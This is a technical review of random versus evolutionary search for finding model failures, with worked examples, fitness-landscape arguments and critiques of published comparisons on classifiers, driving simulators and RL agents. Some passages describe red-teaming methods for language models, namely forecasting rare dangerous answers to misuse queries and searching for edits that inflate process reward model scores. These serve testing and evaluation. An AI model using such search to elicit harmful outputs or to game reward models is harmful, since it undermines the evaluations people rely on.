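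In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers repeatedly and counted how often they contained the dangerous keyword. The forecast of the highest p was off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude. When p stayed below 50% in the evaluation set but rose above it in the larger set, the forecast predicted the rise 75% of the time.

They also used the forecasts to decide how to spend a search budget. To find the query with the highest p, a tester could buy many queries from a cheap model or between a tenth and a hundredth as many from a better one. The forecast picked the right option in 63% of 223 settings, only a little better than the 54% from always picking the option that was more often right. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

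Jones and colleagues prefer forecasting to optimisation because an optimiser can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss failures that would occur by searching the wrong kind of input or stopping at a local optimum. Both objections apply to evolutionary search over tuples. On the face detector with five transformations, the random draws showed only that damage as severe as the evolutionary search found has a probability of at most about 0.005%. Ten million random tuples could therefore contain 500 such cases or none. Jones and colleagues did not run an optimiser alongside their forecasts, so their experiments don't show which approach would have warned of more real failures.

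Forecasting can also miss failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the same method to real user prompts marked as toxic, with p as the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set only eight times the size of the evaluation set.

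Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to three sources. Chance variation in the highest scores usually pushes the forecast up. Curvature in the tail pushes it up if the tail levels off and down if it steepens, as in the second and third rows of the first table here. The forecast is also too low if the evaluation set lacks a rare, dangerous kind of input, as it would be for the classifier in the fourth row. Jones and colleagues generated all the misuse queries on a topic from one set of instructions, which probably made them more alike than real prompts and easier to forecast.

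*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts risk without extrapolating, which is more cautious but can't estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in its sample. It estimates the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds a threshold τ as 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, where F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries at or below τ. Its evaluation set held 30% of 7,725 queries, or about 2,300. If none of those exceeds τ, the formula gives a risk of zero for any n.

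A tester could fit a line to the lowest accuracies among tuples from random search, but not to those from an evolutionary run, because its tuples are not draws from q. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with automated attacks on language models, which find severe failures but do not show how probable they are. They use a staged form of sampling to recover that probability.

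### A protocol for a fair comparison

A comparison between random and evolutionary search needs the following steps.

1. **Fix the problem.** Both searches use the same model, tuples, score and images, and both may return any tuple they have scored, including members of the initial population.
2. **Give both the same total budget.** The total includes every restart and every repeated evaluation, unless the search looks up the stored score. If proposing candidates costs much more in one search than in the other, the tester should match tokens or computing time as well.
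3. **Count the tuning.** Trying three population sizes and three mutation rates at 1,000 evaluations each costs 9,000 evaluations before the real run begins. Random search should get those 9,000 too, or the tester should choose the settings on a different model and report that cost.
4. **Plot the whole budget.** The plot should show the lowest accuracy found after every number of evaluations, with the spread between runs as well as the average. For random search, one long list of N draws is enough for the average curve. The rth-lowest of them is the lowest in a random subset of n with probability C(N − r, n − 1)/C(N, n), so weighting the N accuracies by these probabilities gives the expected minimum for every n. The curve becomes unreliable as n approaches N, where it depends on a handful of draws.
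5. **Use many seeds.** To distinguish a search that reaches some severe failure in 50% of runs from one that reaches it in 80%, a tester needs about 40 runs of each, for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. If the method being compared consists of six restarts, then one run means all six.
6. **Retest the winners.** Each run's best tuple gets a new score on images that neither search has used, and the comparison uses the new scores.

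## When does evolutionary search beat random search, and when does it not?

Even a fair comparison only shows which search did better on the problem it used. Whether the result holds for another model depends on how accuracy varies across tuples. Evolutionary search has an advantage if two conditions hold. First, a tuple with only some of the ingredients of a severe failure must lower accuracy more than a harmless tuple does, so that selection can pick it out. Second, small changes to that tuple must keep most of the damage, because otherwise its children are no more promising than fresh random draws.

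### Slopes, plateaus and deception

Researchers describe this as a fitness landscape. Every tuple is a point, its neighbours are the tuples that differ from it in one element, and its height is the model's accuracy. The goal is to find the lowest point. Where accuracy falls step by step towards a severe failure, the search can follow the slope down.

A plateau is a region where neighbouring tuples all have the same accuracy, so the scores can't guide the search. In a deceptive landscape, the scores lead away from the worst failure. Suppose the photographs in D are slightly too dark. One "brightness up" makes them easier to classify, but three in a row wash them out. A search that favours lower accuracy will tend to discard the first "brightness up", so it is unlikely to reach the third.

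### A failure with five ingredients

In an invented example, a classifier fails badly only when all five places in a tuple hold a harmful element. A random draw puts a harmful element in each place independently, with probability 10%. Each draw therefore finds the failure with probability 0.1⁵, so random search needs 100,000 draws on average.

Compare this with a very simple guided search that keeps one tuple instead of a population. At each step it picks one of the five places at random, redraws the element there, and keeps the new tuple unless accuracy has gone up. Suppose it starts from a harmless tuple and each harmful element lowers accuracy a little. When k places already hold harmful elements, the next redraw adds another with probability

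(5 − k)/5 × 0.1.

The guided search needs an average of 10, 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50 evaluations to find the first through fifth harmful elements, or about 114 in total. It keeps each element it finds, whereas random search has to draw all five at once.

If accuracy falls only when all five harmful elements are present, every other tuple has the same accuracy. The guided search then accepts every change and usually loses harmful elements before it has collected all five. It takes about 114,000 evaluations on average, slightly more than random search. A search that accepted only strict improvements would never leave its starting tuple.

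Real landscapes can lie between these extremes. The table gives the average number of evaluations when accuracy stays flat until a certain number of harmful elements are present, then falls with each additional one.

| Harmful elements present when accuracy first falls | Guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 137 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 347 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 3,407 | 100,000 |
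| 5 | 114,467 | 100,000 |

A short plateau around the harmless tuples barely slows the guided search. Even when accuracy first falls at the fourth harmful element, the guided search is about 29 times faster than random search. Starting with a population also helps. Ten random tuples include at least one with two or more harmful elements 57% of the time, so an evolutionary search often begins beyond a short plateau.

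Deception slows evolutionary search far more than a plateau does. Suppose each of the first four harmful elements raises accuracy, and a population has settled on harmless tuples. With Volpi and Murino's mutation rate of 0.1, a child becomes the failing tuple only if all five places mutate and each receives a harmful element. The probability of this is (0.1 × 0.1)⁵, or one in 10 billion, so evolutionary search would need 100,000 times as many evaluations as random search.

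The benefit of a slope grows with the number of ingredients. With three ingredients, random search needs 1,000 draws and the guided search needs 55 evaluations, so the guided search is 18 times faster. With five, it is nearly 900 times faster. This fits the face detector results, where the gap between the two searches was larger with five transformations than with three, although five transformations also allow more severe failures.

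All these figures assume that redrawing one element leaves the harm done by the others intact, but real elements can interact. For example, an autocontrast step can undo an earlier reduction in contrast, so adding one may remove damage the search had already found. *Symbolic regression by uniform random global search* (Towfighi, 2019) uses "locality" to mean the extent to which similar candidates have similar scores, and cites work showing that evolutionary algorithms need high locality to work efficiently.

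Symbolic regression, the search for an equation that fits a set of data, has little locality because a small edit to an equation can change its output completely. On 100 randomly generated problems, Towfighi found that an evolutionary method reached good fits sooner on simple problems but random search was more dependable on harder ones, perhaps partly because of this poor locality.

Locality also depends on how the search changes its candidates. Volpi and Murino's mutation replaces one whole element, so it keeps four-fifths of a five-element tuple but only two-thirds of a three-element one.

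### Why averaging over many inputs gives partial credit

A single image scored pass or fail gets no partial credit. If its result flips only when the fifth harmful element is added, the first four don't change the score, so the score can't guide the search toward the fifth.

Averaging over many images can turn this into a slope, because some images take fewer harmful elements to misclassify than others. Suppose D holds 1,000 images that the classifier gets right unaltered. One harmful element makes it misclassify 40 of them, a second adds 60 more, a third 150, a fourth 250 and a fifth 300, leaving 200 that it still gets right. Accuracy then falls from 100% to 96%, 90%, 75%, 50% and 20%. Accuracy is now lower with two harmful elements than with one, and the search can use that difference.

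The images have to differ in how easily they fail. If all 1,000 failed only at the fifth harmful element, average accuracy would stay at 100% until then and collapse, so the search would again be on a plateau. The set also has to be large enough to show small drops. If the first harmful element causes failures on 0.5% of images, accuracy on a sample of 30 stays the same 86% of the time, but accuracy on a sample of 1,000 stays the same less than 1% of the time.

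Partial credit takes many model runs when it comes from averaging over extra images. In the example with five ingredients, 114 evaluations on 1,000 images take 114,000 model runs, while random search needs 100,000 to break one particular image that flips at the fifth element. Averaging saves computation when the tester wants a tuple that spoils many images, because random search would then have to run all 1,000 images on every draw, or 100 million model runs in total.

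For failures on single inputs, a tester can often guide the search with less effort by using the model's confidence or another measure of how close the model came to an error, such as Zeng and colleagues' near-miss score.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem says

The deceptive example shows that evolutionary search can do much worse than random search. Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem generalises the point. In Towfighi's summary, all general-purpose optimisation algorithms that never revisit a candidate perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

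A space of four tuples, A to D, shows why. If each tuple either passes or fails, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible landscapes. Suppose the tester tries A first and it fails. In the eight landscapes where A fails, B fails in four and passes in four, as do C and D. If all 16 landscapes are equally likely, the result for A therefore doesn't help the tester choose the next tuple, and no order of testing is better than another. The same reasoning applies to larger spaces and graded scores.

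The theorem does not imply that evolutionary and random search will tie on an actual classifier. In nearly all of the landscapes it averages over, accuracy has no pattern, so a model might be 98% accurate at 1.20 times the original brightness and 3% accurate at 1.24 times. Trained classifiers usually have similar accuracy at neighbouring settings, and a search that exploits this can do better than random search.

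The theorem does rule out claiming that evolutionary search is better in general without assuming anything about the landscape. In *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing*, Neelofar, Smith-Miles and colleagues (2023) apply this lesson to software testing, warning against expecting any one technique to perform best on every kind of program when all have the same computing resources.

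Volpi and Murino's algorithm does not meet the theorem's condition, because it often scores the same tuple more than once. Random search rarely does this, so averaged over all landscapes, it would do better than their algorithm. To beat random search, the algorithm has to gain more from the structure of the landscape than it loses by repeating evaluations.

### When most targets give no slope

Software testing provides a well-studied example of a mostly flat landscape. Automatic test generators try to run as many branches of a program as possible, where a branch is one outcome of a decision such as an "if" statement. Some branches have a slope leading to them. If a branch runs only when an amount equals 5,000, a test with an amount of 4,000 is closer than one with 100, so a genetic algorithm can select it. Other branches run only when a setting is switched on, and because the setting is either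 on or off, no failed test is closer than another. Neelofar and colleagues call the first kind gradient branches and the second kind plateau branches.

Shamshiri, Rojas and colleagues (2018), in *Random or Evolutionary Search for Object-Oriented Test Suite Generation?*, found a much smaller difference between the two searches than they had expected. Evolutionary search covered more of the branches where it had guidance, but it had none for the vast majority of branches. They concluded that random search may be enough to reach high coverage of most classes in object-oriented programs. Towfighi cites a comparison of test generators with similarly small differences, in which an evolutionary algorithm covered 69% of branches, pure random search 65%, and random search with better starting values also 69%.

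Test generation is also easier for random search than finding the worst tuple. A random test is useful if it reaches any branch that earlier tests missed, so coverage builds up over many tests, whereas in the search for the worst tuple only the lowest accuracy found counts.

Random search does worse on complicated programs. Neelofar and colleagues ran six test generators on about 1,100 Java classes, giving each generator two minutes per class and repeating every test ten times. They mapped the classes by features such as size and dependence on other classes, then marked the regions where each generator came within 5% of the best coverage.

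Random testing did this well in 1.3% of the map. A genetic algorithm that targets one branch at a time did so in 3.8%, and MOSA, a genetic algorithm that targets all the uncovered branches together, did so in 63.7%. Evolution alone therefore gained very little over random testing. The one-branch algorithm divides its time equally among the branches, so it spends much of it on branches that are trivial or impossible to reach.

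These percentages are areas of the map, not shares of the classes. Random testing also did about as well as the more elaborate methods on simple classes. Neelofar and colleagues left the simplest classes out of the larger of their two collections, which may partly explain why random search looks weaker here than in Shamshiri and colleagues' study.

### Three recent comparisons

Three newer studies each compare random search with a guided method that the researchers had proposed themselves. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) and *CORTEX-AVD* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) looked for collisions in driving simulators. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) looked for changes to a text that alter a language model's answer. All three gave both methods the same number of evaluations, but the comparisons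 were less equal in other respects.

| Study | Evaluations per method | Runs of each method | How the guided settings were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humeniuk and colleagues | 4,000, of which 3,000 are common to both methods | At least 10 | Settings differ between methods; no tuning cost reported |
| Shimanuki and colleagues | 3,000 in each of six scenarios | 1 per scenario | From preliminary runs outside the budget |
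| Hyun and colleagues | 120,000 | 30 | From earlier studies and a pilot of the genetic algorithm |

**Highway collisions.** Humeniuk and colleagues tested two driving controllers on a two-lane highway with one other car. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, to teach the other car manoeuvres that cause collisions. They then replayed these manoeuvres from new starting positions, lanes and speeds, chosen either at random or by a genetic algorithm. A collision counted only if the other car had left the controller a safe distance to react. The fitness score also increased whenever the cars came closer than that distance, so the genetic algorithm could select near misses.

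The genetic version found more failures on average than the random version on both controllers. On the second controller it found 31% more, a medium effect by Cliff's delta, which measures how often a result from one method exceeds a result from the other. The effect on the first controller was large.

Both versions shared the reinforcement-learning stage, so the difference between them comes from the last 1,000 test runs, which is only ten generations of 100. On the second controller, choosing the starting conditions at random was not significantly better than spending those 1,000 runs on more reinforcement learning, while the genetic algorithm beat both. That makes a weak random baseline a less likely explanation for the gap. However, Humeniuk and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the methods' settings could affect performance.

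The result is about how many failures were found, not how bad the worst one was. A genetic algorithm that finds one collision can find many more by varying it slightly. Humeniuk and colleagues removed near-duplicates before counting, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how many distinct kinds of failure they found.

**Collisions at intersections.** Shimanuki and colleagues simulated two vehicles meeting at an intersection in six scenarios. The search set seven numbers, including speeds, braking and starting distances. A risk score from 0 to 22 gave 10 points for a collision and up to 12 for close or fast approaches. The genetic algorithm's average score beat random sampling's in all six scenarios, by 4% to 37%. Overall, it averaged 9.54, compared with 7.75 for random sampling.

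These are averages over every simulation in a run. A method that concentrates on dangerous settings should raise the average almost by design, so a higher average does not show that it found a worse case. The genetic algorithm produced 31% more collisions than random sampling (3,249 against 2,482), but the difference was not significant in three of the six scenarios. Part of the increase came from producing fewer invalid simulations. Among valid simulations, the collision rate was 23% higher with the genetic algorithm (23.9% against 19.4%).

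The genetic algorithm's lead over random sampling was also small at first. The published totals imply, by subtraction, that it produced only 10% more collisions in the first 20 generations, but 75% more in the last ten. The genetic algorithm was run only once per scenario, so it is unclear how much the result would change with another starting population.

Collisions were also common in this experiment, occurring in almost 14% of random simulations. Shimanuki and colleagues list three earlier driving studies in which random sampling caused collisions in about 4% of tests. Genetic algorithms in those studies reached 7.5%, 13.3% and 30.7%, all larger relative gains than in this experiment. This pattern is consistent with guidance mattering more when random sampling rarely finds failures, but the simulators and scenarios also differed, and the study with the smallest gain had only 200 tests.

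**Altered texts for language models.** A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a system's output should respond to a change in its input. For example, a few spelling mistakes in a product review should not change whether a model classifies the review as positive. Hyun and colleagues started with 240 such relations and searched for groups of 3 to 30 tests, each combining up to four changes to the text. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, both now old, on classifying sentiment and summarising.

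The four guided methods were a single-objective genetic algorithm and three multi-objective evolutionary methods, NSGA-II, SPEA2 and MOEA/D. Testing each on two models and two tasks gave 16 comparisons with random search. The guided method did better in all 16, with a large effect in 13 and a medium effect in three. Hyun and colleagues report these effects as verbal labels, which don't show how many more failures the selected tests would reveal.

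The landscape in this study suits evolutionary search very well. A group's effectiveness is the average of its members' effectiveness, so replacing a weak member with a strong one improves the score whatever else the group contains. A few changes, such as writing "m33t" for "meet" or swapping in synonyms, worked well on both models and both tasks. A tester could probably have found much of the advantage by scoring the 240 relations one at a time and taking the best few, which would have been a more demanding baseline than random groups.

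Some of the gap may also come from how the groups were scored. The comparison rewards groups that use few tokens as well as groups that cause many failures, but the published procedure for random search keeps the group with the most failures, regardless of how many tokens it uses. The algorithms also took different amounts of computing time for the same number of evaluations. MOEA/D, which had the best fitness, took about three times as long as the other algorithms on sentiment and nearly ten times as long on summaries.

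The reported p-values, some near 10⁻⁴⁸, make the evidence look stronger than it is. With 30 independent results per method, an exact p-value could not fall below about 10⁻¹⁷, even if every result from one method beat every result from the other. The tests must therefore have treated many results from the same run as independent.

### Weak baselines and missing results

A badly built random search can make a guided method look good. Towfighi describes a large study of evolutionary symbolic regression in which none of 47 million randomly generated equations met the success criterion. The random search generated its equations with the routine that the evolutionary algorithm used to create its initial population. When Towfighi reproduced that routine, it produced only equations too simple to fit one of the test problems. Crossover and mutation let the evolutionary method build longer equations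 that the random search could not have produced, however many equations it generated.

The same mistake could occur with tuples. If evolutionary search could lengthen its tuples while random search drew only short ones, the comparison would partly measure the difference between their search spaces. Volpi and Murino avoid this by using the same tuple length, N, for both searches.

Unpublished results could also inflate evolutionary search's apparent advantage. Towfighi points to evidence of publication bias in computing research and argues that researchers may feel pressure not to publish experiments in which their algorithm loses to random search. Such results are sometimes published, though. Towfighi cites a study of automatic software repair in which random search beat genetic programming in 23 of 24 cases. Towfighi, who proposed a random method, also has a stake in the question.

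Publication bias could greatly exaggerate the advantage of one method over another, as a rough calculation shows. With ten runs of each method, a difference has to be about 0.9 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, fewer than one study in five will find a significant result, and those that do will report at least 1.8 times the true difference. If only those studies are published, the advantage will look consistent and much larger than it is. The 31% difference on the highway is more vulnerable to this bias than the language-model result, because it may rest on as few as ten runs per method.

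## Which search finds more of the different failures?

A tester who wants to repair a model needs to know how its failures differ, and counting them can mislead. If a hundred tuples all darken an image and reduce its contrast by slightly different amounts, their failures probably share one cause, and one repair may fix them all. The lowest accuracy found is no better a guide, because it describes only one tuple. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that testers should look for informative and diverse faults rather than as many inputs as possible that cause similar car crashes.

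As the members of its population become more alike, evolutionary search tends to produce nearly identical failures from one part of the failure region. In the highway study, it found more collisions than random choice but not significantly more kinds of collision.

In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) measured how much of the failure region each search reaches. They studied searches that optimise several scores at once, including NSGA-II, and found that none covered the region better than random search.

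### Why a Pareto front cannot fill the region

Their geometric argument assumes that the search optimises several numerical scores together using Pareto dominance, and that the failure criterion defines a region with as many dimensions as there are scores.

A tester might score a self-parking car by how close it comes to a pedestrian and how fast it is moving at that moment. If a test fails whenever the car is both too close and too fast, the failures fill an area on a plot of the two scores. The Pareto front is the curve along the edge of that area where the car can't come closer without also being slower, so it can't fill the area.

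With m scores, the failures fill an m-dimensional region, but the Pareto front has at most m − 1 dimensions. Sorokin and colleagues extend this to the test settings. If the tester varies n parameters, the failures fill an n-dimensional region of settings, but the Pareto-optimal settings form a set with at most n − 1 dimensions. A search that converges on that set ends up in only a small part of the failure region.

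The extension to settings does not always hold. If a search has one parameter, x, and minimises both x² and (x − 1)², every x from 0 to 1 is Pareto-optimal, so the optimal settings fill an interval. The extension usually holds when there are at least as many parameters as scores, as in the parking tests, which have three parameters and two scores.

The argument also applies only to where a search ends. A tester can keep every failure found along the way, and those failures may cover much more than the final front does. Measuring how much more requires an experiment.

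### Coverage Inverted Distance

To measure coverage, Sorokin and colleagues define Coverage Inverted Distance (CID). Let Z be a reference set of known failures spread over the whole failure region, and A the failures that a search found. In the form they use,

CID(A, Z) = (1/|Z|) × Σ (distance from z to the nearest member of A), summed over all z in Z.

CID is therefore the average distance from a known failure to the nearest failure the search found, and lower is better. Suppose a classifier fails at brightness levels 1, 2 and 3, where images are too dark, and at 8 and 9, where they are washed out. One search finds a hundred failures between levels 1 and 3, including failures at exactly 1, 2 and 3. Another finds two failures, at levels 2 and 8.

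| Known failure | Distance to nearest of the hundred | Distance to nearest of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 |
| **CID** | **2.2** | **0.6** |

The search with two failures has much better coverage. Another thousand failures between levels 1 and 3 would leave the first search's CID at 2.2.

CID measures spread across settings, not the number of causes. Two distant settings may expose the same weakness, and Sorokin and colleagues did not trace the causes of the failures they found. CID also gives little weight to small regions. If 98 of 100 known failures lie in one broad region and two in a separate small one, a search can miss the small region and still have a low CID.

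### Parking cars and handwritten digits

Sorokin and colleagues tested an industrial automated valet parking system in a simulator, where a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle into the car's path. The search set the car's speed (0.3 to 3 m/s), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 2 m/s) and when the pedestrian starts walking (0 to 5 seconds).

The study also tested a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. The search started from an image of a 5 and shifted points on the curve that draws it. Its goals were to make the network more confident in a wrong digit than in the right one and to make the strokes dimmer.

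The table lists the three failure criteria for each system and the share of tests in a uniform grid that met each criterion. The closeness score combines the car's forward and sideways distances from the pedestrian.

| Criterion | Parking: closeness score and car speed | Share failing | Digits: lead of the wrong label in confidence | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | above 0.7 and above 1 m/s | 3.6% | above 0.5 | 26.6% |
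| Medium | above 0.8 and above 2 m/s | 0.6% | above 0.7 | 24.2% |
| Strict | above 0.9 and above 2 m/s | 0.4% | above 0.95 | 18.1% |

Each search had 2,000 evaluations on the parking system and 1,000 on the digits. NSGA-II ran for 50 generations, with a population of 40 for parking and 20 for the digits. Sorokin and colleagues ran each method ten times, and used 20 different images of a 5 for the digits. The reference sets came from grids of 15,625 parking simulations and 1,000 altered digits.

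The study compared random search with NSGA-II, a diversified NSGA-II and OMOPSO. OMOPSO is a swarm method in which candidates move through the parameter space, guided by good positions the swarm has already found. The diversified NSGA-II adds a score for distance from earlier tests and replaces some of its weakest candidates with random ones in each generation. The CID calculation included every failure that a search found at any stage, not only those on its final front.

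| Parking criterion | Random search | NSGA-II | Diversified NSGA-II | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Medium | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strict | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random search had the lowest average CID under all three parking criteria and on the digits. In one parking run under the loose criterion, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random search found 89, but NSGA-II's were bunched together. In one run under the strict criterion, NSGA-II found 111 and random search found 10, but random search's were again more spread out.

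Across both systems, random search was significantly better than NSGA-II or OMOPSO in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was the comparison with NSGA-II on the parking system under the strict criterion (p = 0.08). Poor tuning probably does not explain these results, because Sorokin and colleagues chose the settings for NSGA-II and OMOPSO in preliminary runs that did not count towards the budget.

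On average, the diversity measures closed 52.1% of the gap between NSGA-II and random search (60.6% for parking and 43.7% for digits). Random search was still significantly better than the diversified NSGA-II under four of the six criteria, and significantly worse under none.

NSGA-II did find its first parking failure sooner, after an average of 1.5 to 4.5 iterations, depending on the criterion, compared with 5 to 10 for random search. The size of this lead is doubtful. If an iteration means 40 evaluations, random search should need one or two iterations to find a failure that 3.6% of tests produce, yet the reported average is five.

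A Pareto search can still be the better choice when the tester wants to recover the Pareto front. When Arif and colleagues measured recovery of a broad front over the whole budget, their search scored 0.704 and random search scored 0.510.

### When random draws miss the region

These results come from conditions that suit random search. Uniform draws that fail are spread evenly over the failure region, like the reference grid, so random search covers the region well once it has found enough failures. Under the strict parking criterion, 2,000 draws produce about eight failures, and on the digits, failures are hardly rare.

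Random search's advantage was smaller when failures were rarer. NSGA-II's CID was 3.2 times as high as random search's under the loose parking criterion and 1.6 times as high under the strict one. The diversified version of NSGA-II covered the strict region better than random search until about 1,500 evaluations, so a tester with half the budget would have ranked those two methods in the opposite order.

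To see what happens with smaller regions, suppose a model has ten separate failure regions, all equally hard to hit. The table gives the average number of regions that 2,000 random draws hit.

| Chance of hitting a given region per draw | Regions reached, out of ten |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.6 |
| 0.01% | 1.8 |
| 0.001% | 0.2 |

An evolutionary run that always ends in one region does worse than random search in the first two rows and better in the third. The two methods do equally well when each region has a probability of about 0.005%. Restarts could help evolutionary search. If five shorter runs each reached one of the ten regions at random, they would find 4.1 different regions on average. But the runs may keep reaching the same region if the slope leading to it is the easiest to climb.

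Volpi and Murino's face detector with five transformations may be such a case, since random search found none of the most severe failures that evolutionary search did.

Coverage is hard to check in such cases because the reference set needs dense sampling. Sorokin and colleagues simulated parking with 25 values for each of three parameters. Those 15,625 simulations took 43 hours by one of the paper's figures and 87 by another. Five parameters with 25 values each would need 9.8 million simulations, which would take more than three years at the faster rate. Even then, the grid can miss a region narrower than its spacing. CID therefore works best on problems small enough for random search to do well.

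### Rewarding novelty and filling a map

Another way to avoid clustering is to change what the search rewards. Novelty search describes each candidate by a list of features, such as how a car moved during a test, and favours candidates whose features are far from those of earlier ones, regardless of damage. Mazouni and colleagues consider it for tests that only pass or fail, because novelty can still guide the search when no passing test is closer to failure than another.

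Map-filling search keeps both aims. Its best-known form is MAP-Elites, which divides the range of features into cells and stores the most damaging candidate found for each. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored candidate and alter it.
2. Measure its features and the damage it does.
3. Find the cell that matches those features.
4. Store the candidate if the cell is empty or if it does more damage than the present occupant.

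Only one of a hundred near-copies with the same features can stay in the collection, because they all fall in the same cell. A mild failure with unusual features stays even if the search has found far worse ones in other cells. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) uses such a map to test self-driving software. For example, roads with three turns and a maximum curvature of 0.2 share a cell, and the map keeps the one on which the car performs worst. *DeepHyperion* (2021), which introduced the test generator used in that paper, counts the cells that contain a failure and measures how far apart they are.

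Mazouni and colleagues applied map-filling search to agents trained by reinforcement learning. They report that it found more diverse faults than a dedicated testing tool did, without using more tests. But a comparison with random testing was less favourable. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tested well-trained agents on four simulated control tasks. They ran each method 20 times and recorded the average number of tests it needed to find its first failure.

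| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random testing | MAP-Elites | Prior Random Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 226 | 492 | 1,617 | 63 |
| Land a spacecraft | 164 | 533 | 567 | 70 |
| Drive a car out of a valley | 56 | 2,177 | 656 | 444 |
| Keep a humanoid walking | 112 | 1,261 | 1,789 | 525 |

MAP-Elites reached a failure sooner than random testing only on the valley task. There, low rewards surround the failures, so the reward can guide the search toward them. On the pole task, all passing tests earn the same reward, so it can't guide the search. Lin and colleagues adapted some of the MAP-Elites settings from another task, so better tuning might have improved its results.

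Time to the first failure is also a poor measure of variety, which is the main purpose of a map. Lin and colleagues found that MAP-Elites missed a group of failures on the pole task, in which the cart starts near the left edge and hardly moves, and that more tests were unlikely to reveal them. According to their analysis, MAP-Elites concentrates on altering a failing test once it has found one. Its tests were much less spread out than random ones on all four tasks, though that measure includes passing tests and is based on starting conditions rather than on how the agent fails.

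Lin and colleagues' method, Prior Random Testing, spreads tests more evenly than chance does. It finds the parameter with the largest gap between earlier tests, places the new value in that gap, and sets the other parameters using only earlier tests with similar values. It needed at least 58% fewer tests than plain random testing to find a first failure. Some of that gain comes from prior knowledge, because the tester specifies where the task is hardest and the method tests there first. The results therefore don't show how much even spacing contributes on its own.

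The method of random sampling can matter more than the choice between random and guided search. In *Searching for test data with feature diversity*, Feldt and Poulding (2017) generated arithmetic expressions to cover 1,152 combinations of length and number of digits. Random sampling with one fixed, randomly chosen setting of the generator covered 39.6% of them. When they kept redrawing the setting and used a more flexible generator, random sampling covered up to 52.5%, almost the same as the 52.7% from a hill-climbing search that rewarded novelty. Hill climbing took 236 seconds, while the random versions with the same generator took 349 to 980. The study measured only the variety of the inputs and did not look for failures.

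In *Diverse Prompts* (2025), map-filling search did better than random search on language-model prompts. MAP-Elites filled over 60% of the map with high-performing prompts in 21 of 28 runs, while random search did so in six. The difference was statistically significant on only two tasks. Since the search was for prompts that work well, the result supports map-filling as a way to find variety but doesn't show that it finds more kinds of failure.

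Any count of different failures also depends on how the tester defines "different". *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) groups failing tests by the path the agent took and counts each group once. This removes near-copies from the count. But the grouping method, K-means, requires the tester to set the number of groups in advance, and that number limits how many different failures a search can appear to find.

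Maps have a similar limit. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) searches for edits that inflate the scores given by models that grade step-by-step reasoning. Its map has 25 cells, for five types of edit at five sizes, and the paper states that covering this map does not mean covering all possible failures. A tester who fills all 25 cells has found a successful edit of each type at each size, but may have missed a weakness that depends on something else, such as the subject of the problem.

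## Are the failures found realistic enough to matter?

Turning every picture black reduces any digit classifier to chance accuracy, which is about 10% when the ten digits are equally common. This is lower than the 12.2% that Volpi and Murino reached with evolutionary search. A search that only minimises accuracy would therefore rank this transformation above theirs, even though people couldn't read the black pictures either.

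If some tuples in the search space erase the image, a larger budget makes the search more likely to return one of them instead of a real failure. Suppose that 1% of tuples cause real failures and another 0.1% erase the image, which lowers accuracy further. The lowest-accuracy tuple among 100 random draws has about a 10% chance of being one that erases the image. That chance rises to 63% with 1,000 draws and nearly 100% with 10,000. An evolutionary search that minimizes accuracy may find such a tuple sooner.

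### The missing constraint

Volpi and Murino write down the condition that would exclude such tuples:

O(x) = O(T(x)) for every image x in D.

Here O is an oracle, a judge that always gives the right label. The condition requires O to give each image the same label before and after the transformation. Volpi and Murino's search does not check this condition. They rely instead on short tuples of simple colour operations and leave an explicit constraint to future work.

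Taken literally, the condition would rule out a tuple because of one unreadable picture in 1,000, even if the model also misread 800 clear ones. A tester could instead compare the model with people. If people label 95% of the transformed images correctly and the model labels only 20% correctly, then at least 75% of the images are readable but mislabeled by the model.

A tester can also judge only the new image. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) defines a failure as an image for which the model's label differs from the oracle's. This matters when a transformation changes the right answer. A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a model that answers "9" is correct, but a tester who kept the old label would record an error.

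Volpi and Murino's retraining results suggest that their tuples mostly left the digits intact. After training on damaging tuples, the networks still read about 98% of digits under the worst tuple that either search could find, which would be impossible if the digits had disappeared. None of the 10,000 random draws erased the digits, so by the rule of three, tuples that do so make up at most about 0.03% of the space. Most of the worst 0.1% for the ordinary networks must therefore be real failures. However, a network may be able to read digits too faint for a person to see.

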